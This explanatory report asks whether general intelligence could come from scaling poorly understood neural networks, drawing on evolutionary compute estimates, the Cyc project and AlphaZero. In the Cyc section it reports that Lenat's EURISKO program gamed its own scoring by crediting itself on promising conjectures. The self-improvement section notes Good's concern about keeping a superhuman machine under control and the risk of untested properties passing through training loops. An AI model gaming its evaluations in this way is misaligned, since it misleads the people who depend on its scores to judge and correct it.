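# Whether general intelligence could come from scaling systems nobody fully understands

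## What is being asked, and what "poorly understood" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a capable human. Companies such as OpenAI hope to reach it by scaling, which means training neural networks (large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers inside) on ever more data with ever more computing power, while keeping the basic method the same. Scaling has produced systems that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, but nobody can fully explain how the trained systems do it. The question is whether scaling could produce AGI without a theory of intelligence to guide its builders, and what would follow if AI systems then took over the work of building better AI systems.

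Definitions of AGI differ enough to change the answer, so a forecast means little unless it specifies which definition it uses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasts from the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions. Language models drafted most of its prose and the researchers checked it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another proposal uses tests from human psychology to score a system across ten cognitive domains; OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Forecasts also vary greatly with wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for "full automation of labor" it was 2116.

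### Training: the recipe and the result

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. It multiplies its inputs by internal numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple fixed function, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

Take the smallest possible case, a network with one weight *w* that outputs *w* times its input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2, which misses by 4. A common convention squares the miss, so the error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, meaning how fast it changes as *w* changes, and here the slope is −16. The minus sign means that a larger *w* would bring the error down. The training program therefore moves *w* a little way against the slope:

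new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8 and the error falls from 16 to 5.76. Another round takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. After a few dozen rounds, *w* is almost exactly 3. Nobody typed a 3 into the program, but anyone who looks at the finished network can see that it multiplies by three.

A language model gets its weights by the same kind of correction, applied to billions of weights at once. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the program feeds the network a stretch of human text, and the network outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. Backpropagation computes the slope for every weight,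 and the program adjusts all the weights slightly before moving to the next batch of text. Since 2024 developers have relied much more on a further stage, reinforcement learning (RL), to make models reason at length. The model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to make the steps of successful attempts more likely.

Engineers can inspect every line of that training program, but they do not write the weights it produces. Those weights are billions of numbers. Developers can print any of them, but none is labeled, and one ability may depend on a great many of them together. Nobody knows how to work out what a whole large language model is doing from its weights, the way one can read "multiply by three" from the toy network.

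### Three levels of understanding

"Poorly understood" can therefore be true or false of the same system, depending on what one is trying to understand.

People understand the training procedure well, in the sense that they can write it down, run it again and say what each step does. They understand less about why it works so well. Reducing the error on one body of text could in principle produce a network that memorises that text and is useless on any other, and researchers can only partly explain why this mostly doesn't happen.

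Developers have also fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's average error from its size, data and computation. These formulas are good enough to plan with, but they don't explain why the trend holds. They also predict only average error, which isn't enough to determine which new tasks a larger model will be able to do.

A trained system's mechanism is what the network computes, step by step, when it gives a particular answer. Interpretability research has explained some pieces of this mechanism in some models. In this report, "poorly understood" refers to the mechanism, and a system is "opaque" if people know the method used to train it but mostly don't understand the mechanism it learned.

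The developers of a large neural network can inspect all of it and follow every multiplication, and still not know what the multiplications do together. This kind of opacity is not caused by secrecy, unlike that of a program the British mathematician Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He had put it on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, and it answered any sixteen-figure number with another. Turing defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a number not yet tried, but an outsider who obtained the program could have followed its instructions and seen the rule.

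### Three claims about the route to AGI

People who argue over whether scaling "will work" are often arguing about different claims. The *fixed-method claim* is that today's training method will reach AGI, given enough computation and data. The *trial-and-error claim* is that scale will reach AGI when combined with new methods, which researchers find by experiment rather than derive from a theory of intelligence. The *theory-first claim* is that people need a principled theory of intelligence before they can build AGI.

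The failure of the fixed-method claim would not by itself favor the theory-first claim over finding new methods by trial and error, though much of the debate treats it as a win for theory-first. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to the fixed-method claim, 50 percent to new methods being necessary and found by experiment, and 20 percent to the theory-first claim. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the chance that nobody ever builds AGI.) If that person then learns only that more computation alone is not enough, trial and error rises to about 71 percent and theory-first to about 29. Both are more likely than before, but the odds between them are still five to two.

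According to Sarma and colleagues, the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is arguably whether scaling existing architectures will suffice or whether AGI will require fundamentally new approaches. Posing the question this way adds to the confusion because it groups together everyone who doubts that scaling will suffice. Some of the doubters they describe expect a few targeted improvements to close the gap in the 2030s, while others think deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, has limits that only a radical departure can overcome. Most of them still expect AGI to come through deep learning.

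Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds that language models which produce text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence, Sarma and colleagues report, because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. If he is right, this is a strong objection to the fixed-method claim. His proposed replacement, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. His programme is partly guided by theory, since it starts from a view of what a mind needs, but the system would still be a trained neural network, and its builders would still have only an unlabelled list of weights to interpret. If it worked, AGI would have come from a different method but would probably be just as opaque.

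A long period in which neither new methods nor larger computers led to further progress would be evidence for the theory-first claim. So would a system that was designed from a theory of intelligence and could do what no experimentally developed system could. A disappointing large model would not be enough on its own.

Any statement of the fixed-method claim needs a date, because "today's method" keeps changing. In 2020 it meant pretraining on text, and now it usually includes reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as well. If the claim made today comes true, the 2020 claim could still have been false, and the success would be due to the trial and error that changed the method.

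### Early statements of the idea

Turing turned to learning machines partly because writing a full program by hand would take too long. He guessed that a program able to carry on a written conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. Sixty programmers working at his own pace of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write it, if none of their work had to be discarded. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

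Turing wrote that nobody should expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help. This is close to the trial-and-error claim, but it adds that partial understanding speeds up the search, which can go on without full understanding. Turing also saw a drawback, which is that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour.

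Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had tried to teach one small child machine by reward and punishment, and did not consider the experiment really successful. He also thought reward and punishment could only be part of the teaching, because a pupil taught by them alone receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. This limit helps explain why reinforcement learning alone is a slow way to train a language model from nothing, and why pretraining, which supplies a correction at every word, comes first.

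According to Muehlenbein's *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, the mathematician John von Neumann, unlike some of his contemporaries, doubted that learning from a teacher could produce artificial intelligence. He worked instead on complexity, probabilistic logic and self-reproducing automata.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, is harder to classify. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with a claim close to the theory-first one, that people need to understand more about the human brain or human thought to design such a machine. He offered a theory in which overlapping groups of neurons carry memories and meanings. But he expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters, alongside an ordinary computer. The network would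 learn by reinforcement. An artificial synapse's strength would have a small chance of rising one step each time the synapse helped to activate or inhibit an artificial neuron, and a small chance of falling one step if the synapse was idle for long enough.

Good thought such a network could learn the meanings of words much as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve every problem of semantics first. They would find the right settings by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. Even then, he expected his theory to explain only part of the machine's behaviour. On scale, he guessed that if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, doubling the cost could probably make it ultraintelligent, but he gave no argument for the factor of two. He wrongly forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end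 of the twentieth century.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, named the modern version "prosaic AGI" in 2016. By his definition, such an AGI can replicate human behaviour, but building it reveals no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) describes it more briefly as AI that looks like current AI systems. His 2016 definition covers the fixed-method claim and much of the trial-and-error claim, since people can find a better training trick without learning what intelligence is.

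Christiano made a modest case for taking prosaic AGI seriously, putting its chance above 10 percent and seeing no convincing argument against it. He argued that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that required people to understand how to think. People could also already write code that might work, given a large enough computer and a lot of adjusting. His practical reason was that building AGI this way would not necessarily teach anyone how to align it, or make it try to do what people want, so work on that problem could start at once with existing systems.

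Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, were much more pessimistic about aligning a system of this kind, and some of them thought that a safe AGI would need a far deeper understanding of intelligence. That view concerns what people need in order to build AGI *safely*, so it differs from the theory-first claim, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone can hold it and still expect others to build an opaque AGI without that understanding.

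### Why the route matters for self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Sarma and colleagues define it by the ability to automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Current systems contribute to their successors by helping with code or experiment design, but they don't meet this definition.

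The classic argument for recursive self-improvement (RSI) is Good's. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

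Good's argument gets from "better machines" to an "explosion" only if the designers' skill grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, a premise he did not supply. If each generation's gain is instead half the previous one, with gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, improvement never stops but the total never passes 20. Whether skill would grow faster than difficulty is an empirical question.

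How people reach AGI bears on that. If the fixed-method claim is right, a successor mainly needs more computation, and AI researchers would help mostly by making chips and training runs cheaper. If progress comes from trial and error, AI research is largely a matter of proposing a change, training a model with it, measuring the result and keeping what helps. An AI system could do all of this without a theory of intelligence, as people do now, limited by the computation and time that experiments take. If the theory-first claim is right, automated experiments would stall until a person or machine produced the theory.

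Sarma and colleagues describe a sceptical position that applies across these cases: current architectures may be unable to reach AGI and also unable to invent the architectures that could, because inventing them takes a conceptual leap. On this view, people have to make that leap, through theory or a lucky experiment, before self-improvement can start.

Trial and error also affects what the successor is like. A loop that keeps whatever raises a score selects for what the tests measure, but it can also pass along properties the tests miss. As long as nobody understands the mechanism, neither the people nor the AI systems running the loop can rule that out by reading the weights.

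## Biological evolution: general intelligence without a designer

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it did so in humans without a designer or any understanding of intelligence. Animals vary, and the traits of those that leave more descendants spread. Some people conclude that a large enough search can produce intelligence without any theory of it, and that AI developers with large enough computers could run such a search.

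Both premises are hard to dispute, and together they refute the most extreme theory-first claim, that general intelligence cannot arise unless somebody understands it. A more modest theory-first claim could still be true, that people need a theory because they cannot carry out a search as long as evolution's. Whether they could carry one out depends on how much searching evolution needed and how much of it they would have to repeat.

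### What the argument assumes

In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the pursuit of machine intelligence to the history of flight, where birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

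Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this leaves open how engineers would do it, and they distinguish two arguments. The *argument from problem difficulty* is that if blind selection could find intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it somehow. This relies on optimism about engineers, which needs separate evidence. With enough of that optimism, the argument would not need evolution. The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is that people could copy the process itself, with programs that mutate, test and select other programs, once computers can match the amount of selection that happened in nature.

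Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. We can't infer this assumption from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth.

### The selection effect

Everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This would be true whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Our existence therefore doesn't seem to tell us which case we are in. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence comes only from places where somebody exists to collect it. If intelligence takes that much luck, a developer who repeated Earth's evolution on a computer would almost certainly not produce it, and might have to simulate a vast number of planets to succeed once.

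How strongly the evolution of intelligence on Earth suggests that it evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the class of all observers. Every evolved civilisation sees that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether such evolution is easy or hard, so the observation favours neither case. The self-indication assumption adds that one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Among a million planets with life, there would be a million civilisations if intelligence evolved on all of them, but only one if it evolved on one in a million. Under this assumption, someone who began with even odds between these two hypotheses should now favour easy evolution by a million to one.

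Self-indication therefore rescues the evolutionary argument almost completely, but Shulman and Bostrom note that it also requires anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. People who find that unacceptable need evidence from the evolutionary record.

### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence, and whatever it requires, in their own ancestry, but not elsewhere. Cases in which the same ability evolved independently in other lineages are therefore evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

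Intelligence has evolved separately in several lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which are also intelligent, separated from our line about 100 million years ago. These cases are good evidence that no great barrier lies between the first simple nervous systems and fairly clever animals.

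Shulman's slides list at least three possibilities that the convergent evolution of animal intelligence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be extremely hard. Or the wormlike common ancestor may, by great luck, have had a kind of brain that was easy to extend, which all these lineages inherited. Nervous systems of the relevant kind evolved only once, so convergence can't show that they were easy to evolve. Clever animals may also use methods that don't extend to human thought, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other subjects. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and the first species with human-level intelligence may prevent others from evolving, so the absence of a second one is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks.

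The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of our evolution is some further evidence that intelligence is rare. Intelligence took over 4 billion years to appear on Earth, close to the whole period in which the planet can support life, and there is no obvious reason why the typical time for it to evolve should fall so near that limit. If the typical time were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer than the limit, and that Earth was lucky.

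However, the same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there could have been. Call a step "hard" if its expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Earth's evolution took about 80 percent of the available time, so among planets that succeed with *n* hard steps, the share that finish as early as Earth did is about 0.8ⁿ. For seven hard steps this is 21 percent, the figure the economist Robin Hanson calculated. For a hundred it is about one in five billion. So we can be fairly confident that evolution didn't pass through hundreds of hard steps, and on this model at most one is likely to have come in the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. But the model doesn't limit how hard each step was, and a single one could be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

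Shulman and Bostrom conclude that without the self-indication assumption, the record gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support, which seems right. For AI, the most useful evidence is about what happened after nervous systems appeared, since developers already have artificial neurons and don't need to reinvent cells.

### How much computation did it take?

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, repeating the search could take far too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that some 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time. They counted 10²⁴ in insects, a deliberately high figure, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. They calculated that replaying a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, abbreviated FLOP) per second. The range is so wide because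 nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They thought an engineer could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, but they could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known later estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model using 2020 methods. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, a model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from the definition of AGI, though a system that met either might well meet the other. Cotra compared training such a model with several biological quantities,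 which she called anchors.

The *evolution anchor* is all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra puts that period at roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ operations a second, and assumes that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

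Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates. A year at those rates comes to between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total, so Cotra's figure lies towards the low end of their range. (The cheapest neuron model they mention seems to give a low end nearer 3 × 10⁴¹, which would make the two estimates nearly equal there.)

The *lifetime anchor* is the computation a human brain performs from birth to about age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because artificial networks need far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used without transformative results, which raised her median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

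For the *genome anchor*, Cotra imagined a model that runs on about as much computation as a brain but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each training example would last years, like an animal's life, because evolution takes that long to test whether an animal learns well. If the model needs one five-year example for each adjustable number and runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, training takes about 10³³ FLOP. Cotra instead used a fitted scaling law with wide uncertainty and got a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

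According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Anchor | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Weight she gave it | Multiple of Grok 4's run | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
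| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 20 | 2 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 6 million | 10 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 200 trillion | 20 |

Cotra gave most of the remaining weight, 65 percent, to estimates based on scaling up ordinary neural networks to about the size of a brain, with medians from 10³¹ to 10³⁸. She gave 10 percent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Grok 4's training run used 500 times the compute of the unadjusted lifetime estimate and did not transform the economy, so Cotra was right that training would be less efficient than a child's learning.

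### Twenty years, if the trend held

The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the size of Grok 4's training run. Fivefold annual growth would cover that gap in log(2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ log 5 years, or about 20.5. Epoch's margin of error for the growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold, which gives 24 to 18 years. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds only about 1.4 years, so the result is not very sensitive to the size of the requirement as long as the growth continues.

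It probably can't continue that long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The leading developers have also grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI argues that once they use most of the supply, their growth will depend on total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

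*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises the limits Cotra assumed: the price of computation falls to a millionth of its 2020 level over fifty years, and spending on a single run stops at 1 percent of US GDP, now about $200 billion. Starting from her optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, those limits allow a run of about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That would be enough for the genome anchor but is five million times too small for the evolution anchor. She also allowed for better algorithms cutting the evolution requirement by up to 100,000 times, to 10³⁶ FLOP, which is still out of reach at today's GDP. Developers therefore can't expect to afford a brute-force repeat of evolution by 2046.

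Better algorithms could also shorten the wait. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, identifies algorithmic progress as Cotra's largest error. She assumed that training methods would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch later estimated about 200 percent. With that figure and a slower estimate of growth in computation, 3.6-fold a year, "effective" computation grows 10.7-fold a year and the 20-year gap shrinks to 14 years. But nobody knows whether such improvements can continue for 14 factors of ten. They also come from people finding new methods, so a forecast that relies on them supports the trial-and-error claim more than the fixed-method claim.

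### How far training resembles evolution

Modern AI developers use gradient descent, the method from the earlier one-weight example, rather than simulating evolution. Both processes keep improving on what came before without anyone understanding the result, but they differ in ways that affect the argument.

Gradient descent adjusts the weights within an architecture that engineers have already fixed, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections. Evolution varied the architecture, along with bodies and the rules by which brains learn. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, too few to store the equivalent of trained weights for a brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Evolution instead produced compact instructions for growing a brain that then learns. Its closest counterpart in AI is researchers trying out architectures and training methods, while gradient descent is closer to learning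 within one lifetime.

This weakens any argument from evolution to the fixed-method claim. Evolution shows that blind trial and error over *designs* can work, but it is little evidence about whether one particular design will be enough. Shulman and Bostrom mention that an early kind of nervous system could have filled every niche and blocked better ones, and that engineers might reach similar dead ends, though people can start again more easily. A fixed architecture still leaves room for other ways of learning, however, because training can produce a network with its own internal way of learning new tasks. Cotra thought a transformative model would probably need this ability, and that training it might take a lot of computation, because telling which of two models learns better could take months or years of simulated experience.

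The comparison of totals is also uneven, because 10⁴¹ includes every animal that failed, whereas 5 × 10²⁶ covers only one final training run. Developers run many experiments first, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes one researcher as saying they are putting "a lot of total compute" into finding the best training recipes. If experiments take ten times as much computation as the final run, the 20-year gap shrinks by a little under a year and a half.

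Gradient descent also gets far more information from each trial. Every batch of text yields a correction for every weight, while an animal's whole life yields little more than its number of surviving offspring, which depends heavily on luck. Cotra estimates that DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on about 10²³ FLOP, less than one second's worth of evolution. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, she argues, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. So 10⁴¹ FLOP is probably far too high for skills that gradient descent can reach. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, cut the anchor's weight to 3 percent for a similar reason, according to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

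Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Developers can directly reward the abilities they want, which should save a lot of computation if they have a test that measures those abilities.

Including the environment, by contrast, raises the estimate. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts the computation in neurons but leaves out the world in which the animals lived. That world already existed for evolution, but a developer would have to simulate it. Estimates collected in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* range from 10⁴⁵ FLOP, based on thermodynamics, to 10⁶⁰ for a simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules. Using robots in the real world would avoid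 the simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that important stages of evolution might then take millions of years. They doubt that a close copy of nature is the best environment for producing intelligence, and the success of programs trained in simple artificial worlds supports this view.

Language models learn from text written by people whom evolution had already made intelligent, so developers don't have to repeat most of the evolutionary process. But no animal became intelligent by reading, so evidence on whether learning from text can produce general intelligence has to come from AI systems rather than from evolution.

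## Cyc and the game-playing programs: hand-built knowledge against computation

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat also hoped for a machine that would learn by reading, but he thought people would first have to supply the knowledge that writers assume readers already have. In 1984 he started Cyc, the best-known attempt to write common sense into a computer by hand. Over the following decades, the developers of game-playing programs relied less on hand-written knowledge and more on computation, and their programs came to beat the best human players.

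People often cite these two histories together as evidence that AI developers don't need to understand intelligence. But they count against the theory-first claim only if Cyc's builders had a theory of intelligence, and they mostly didn't.

### Why Lenat began with common sense

Lenat had already built two programs that made discoveries. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules for finding interesting new ones. It reached the concept of prime numbers, then stopped finding anything interesting. Its successor, EURISKO, could also write new rules for itself. One of these rules earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. EURISKO also eventually stopped making progress.

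Lenat blamed a lack of knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued in *CYC* (1985) that people usually learn something new by finding a similar thing they already know and noting the differences, so a program with more knowledge should learn more easily. For example, a program that already contained a comparison between medicine and warfare, and a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, could propose a medical version of the rule and fill in most of the details.

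Cyc's developers planned to spend a decade building its store of knowledge. In a later article also called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) described the goal as a critical mass of about a million hand-written assertions. From the mid-1990s, Cyc was meant to use these to collect more knowledge by reading and machine learning.

### How Cyc reasons

An assertion in Cyc is a sentence in a formal language. "People love their children" becomes:

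∀x ∀y ((person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y))

This means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. A program called an inference engine combines such assertions to answer questions. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of asking whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step.

The engine first assumes that the person is not smiling. It combines "a daughter is one of a person's children" with the assertion above to get "people love their daughters", so this person loves this daughter. It also uses the assertions that taking a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and that happy people smile. After about half a dozen more reasoning steps, the engine contradicts its starting assumption, so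 it answers yes. The answer is very likely rather than certain, because some parents don't love their children, but a Cyc user can inspect every step that led to it.

To decide what to write, Cyc's staff read passages of ordinary text and looked for what the author had left unsaid. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that the wet head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, in this case "animals have heads". Generalising also saved work. For 10,000 kinds of living thing, Cyc would have needed tens of millions of assertions to record that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is an oak and so on, but one rule about the biological family tree replaced them all.

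### Forty years of results

The date when Cyc was expected to start learning for itself kept being pushed back. Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, a midterm report, argued that the project might finish within five years. In 1995 Cyc had a million assertions, after 100 person-years of work, and Lenat had very high hopes for its reading and learning over the next ten years. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's move into commercial use. In one case it flagged possible insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. But in 2023 the staff were still checking each assertion by hand before entering it.

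In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu says it produced 30 million rules and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 a rule. He finds no evidence of general intelligence. Outsiders had few chances to look for such evidence. According to Stanford Magazine, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned Cyc in a short session in 1994 and found that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of the claims about it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that other researchers may have stayed away because the system was closed.

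Cyc's builders started from the idea that much of thinking is logical inference from stored knowledge. Wolfram (2023) says in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)* that this idea would have been familiar to Aristotle and Leibniz. But it didn't specify how to represent the world or how to reason quickly, and the builders worked those things out largely by trial and error. They replaced their first formal language because it handled beliefs and three-way relations badly. They gave each assertion a numerical certainty, then dropped most of the numbers because dozens of people were making them up. They wrote several partial theories of time and causality that covered the common cases, instead of looking for a general theory of either.

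Cyc's inference engine had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any question. Lenat's team switched it off in about 2013, after more than a million queries in a row ran out of time when they reached it. Cyc instead relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. One looks up chains of location to answer questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the staff would show its reasoning to a human expert, ask how the expert avoided so many steps, and often write another reasoner.

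People built Cyc mostly by hand and by experiment, and they could read what it contained. It never came to learn mostly on its own, which is good evidence against writing general intelligence out fact by fact, but only weak evidence against the claim that a theory of intelligence has to come first.

Lenat was also wrong about learning from text. In 1995 he wrote that word statistics could not determine whom "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". By 2019, a language model with extra training on similar puzzles could solve about 90 percent of a standard set. Lenat and Marcus later argued for combining language models with Cyc's approach, because a language model's answer comes without reasoning that anyone can audit. That argument is about trust, so it would still apply if language models outperformed Cyc at everything.

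### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, chose its moves by searching ahead. Suppose one move allows two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −5 to the computer, while another allows replies worth +1 and 0. A good opponent would answer the first move with the −5 reply, so the second move is better. Deep Blue applied this reasoning to long sequences of moves. According to Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, it examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined two. It had 480 specialised chips, and Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimated that each did the work of a computer running 100 billion instructions a second.

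Deep Blue also contained a lot of human chess knowledge. Its developers chose about 8,000 features for scoring a position, such as the safety of the king, and set many of the weights by hand. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Programmers could not simply apply the same method to Go, where a typical position allows far more moves and nobody had found a good formula for scoring positions.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned to score positions by playing against itself. A neural network takes in a position and outputs two things: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses both to guide its search, which usually finds better moves than the network alone would. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result. The improved network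 then guides the next search. For each position, the training error is essentially:

(result − predicted result)² − Σ (search's share for each move × log of the network's probability for it)

AlphaZero started from random weights and trained without human games. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, it was stronger than Stockfish, then among the best conventional chess programs. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined only about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so most of the extra computation had gone into training.

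AlphaZero's developers still supplied the rules of each game, the form of the network, the search method and the way to encode a board. The rules mattered a great deal because they let the program simulate any move perfectly and gave every game a clear result. Few problems outside games can be simulated perfectly or have a clear result. MuZero, a 2019 successor, matched AlphaZero's strength while learning its own model of how each game unfolds, so it depended less on supplied rules, but it still needed a clear score.

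### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general argument from this history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that when researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that can use more computation does much better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the two general methods he named were search and learning. He gave the falling price of computation as the main reason. Researchers who assume that available computing power will stay fixed try to make up for its limits with human knowledge, and that effort will look wasted once computers are a thousand times faster.

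Sutton concluded that developers should build in methods for discovering things, and leave out what people have already discovered. This is an induction from a few cases, and it relies on computation continuing to get cheaper. It also supports the trial-and-error claim more than the fixed-method claim, since people had to invent the search and learning methods that won. (Sutton himself later criticised language models, partly because they depend on text written by people.)

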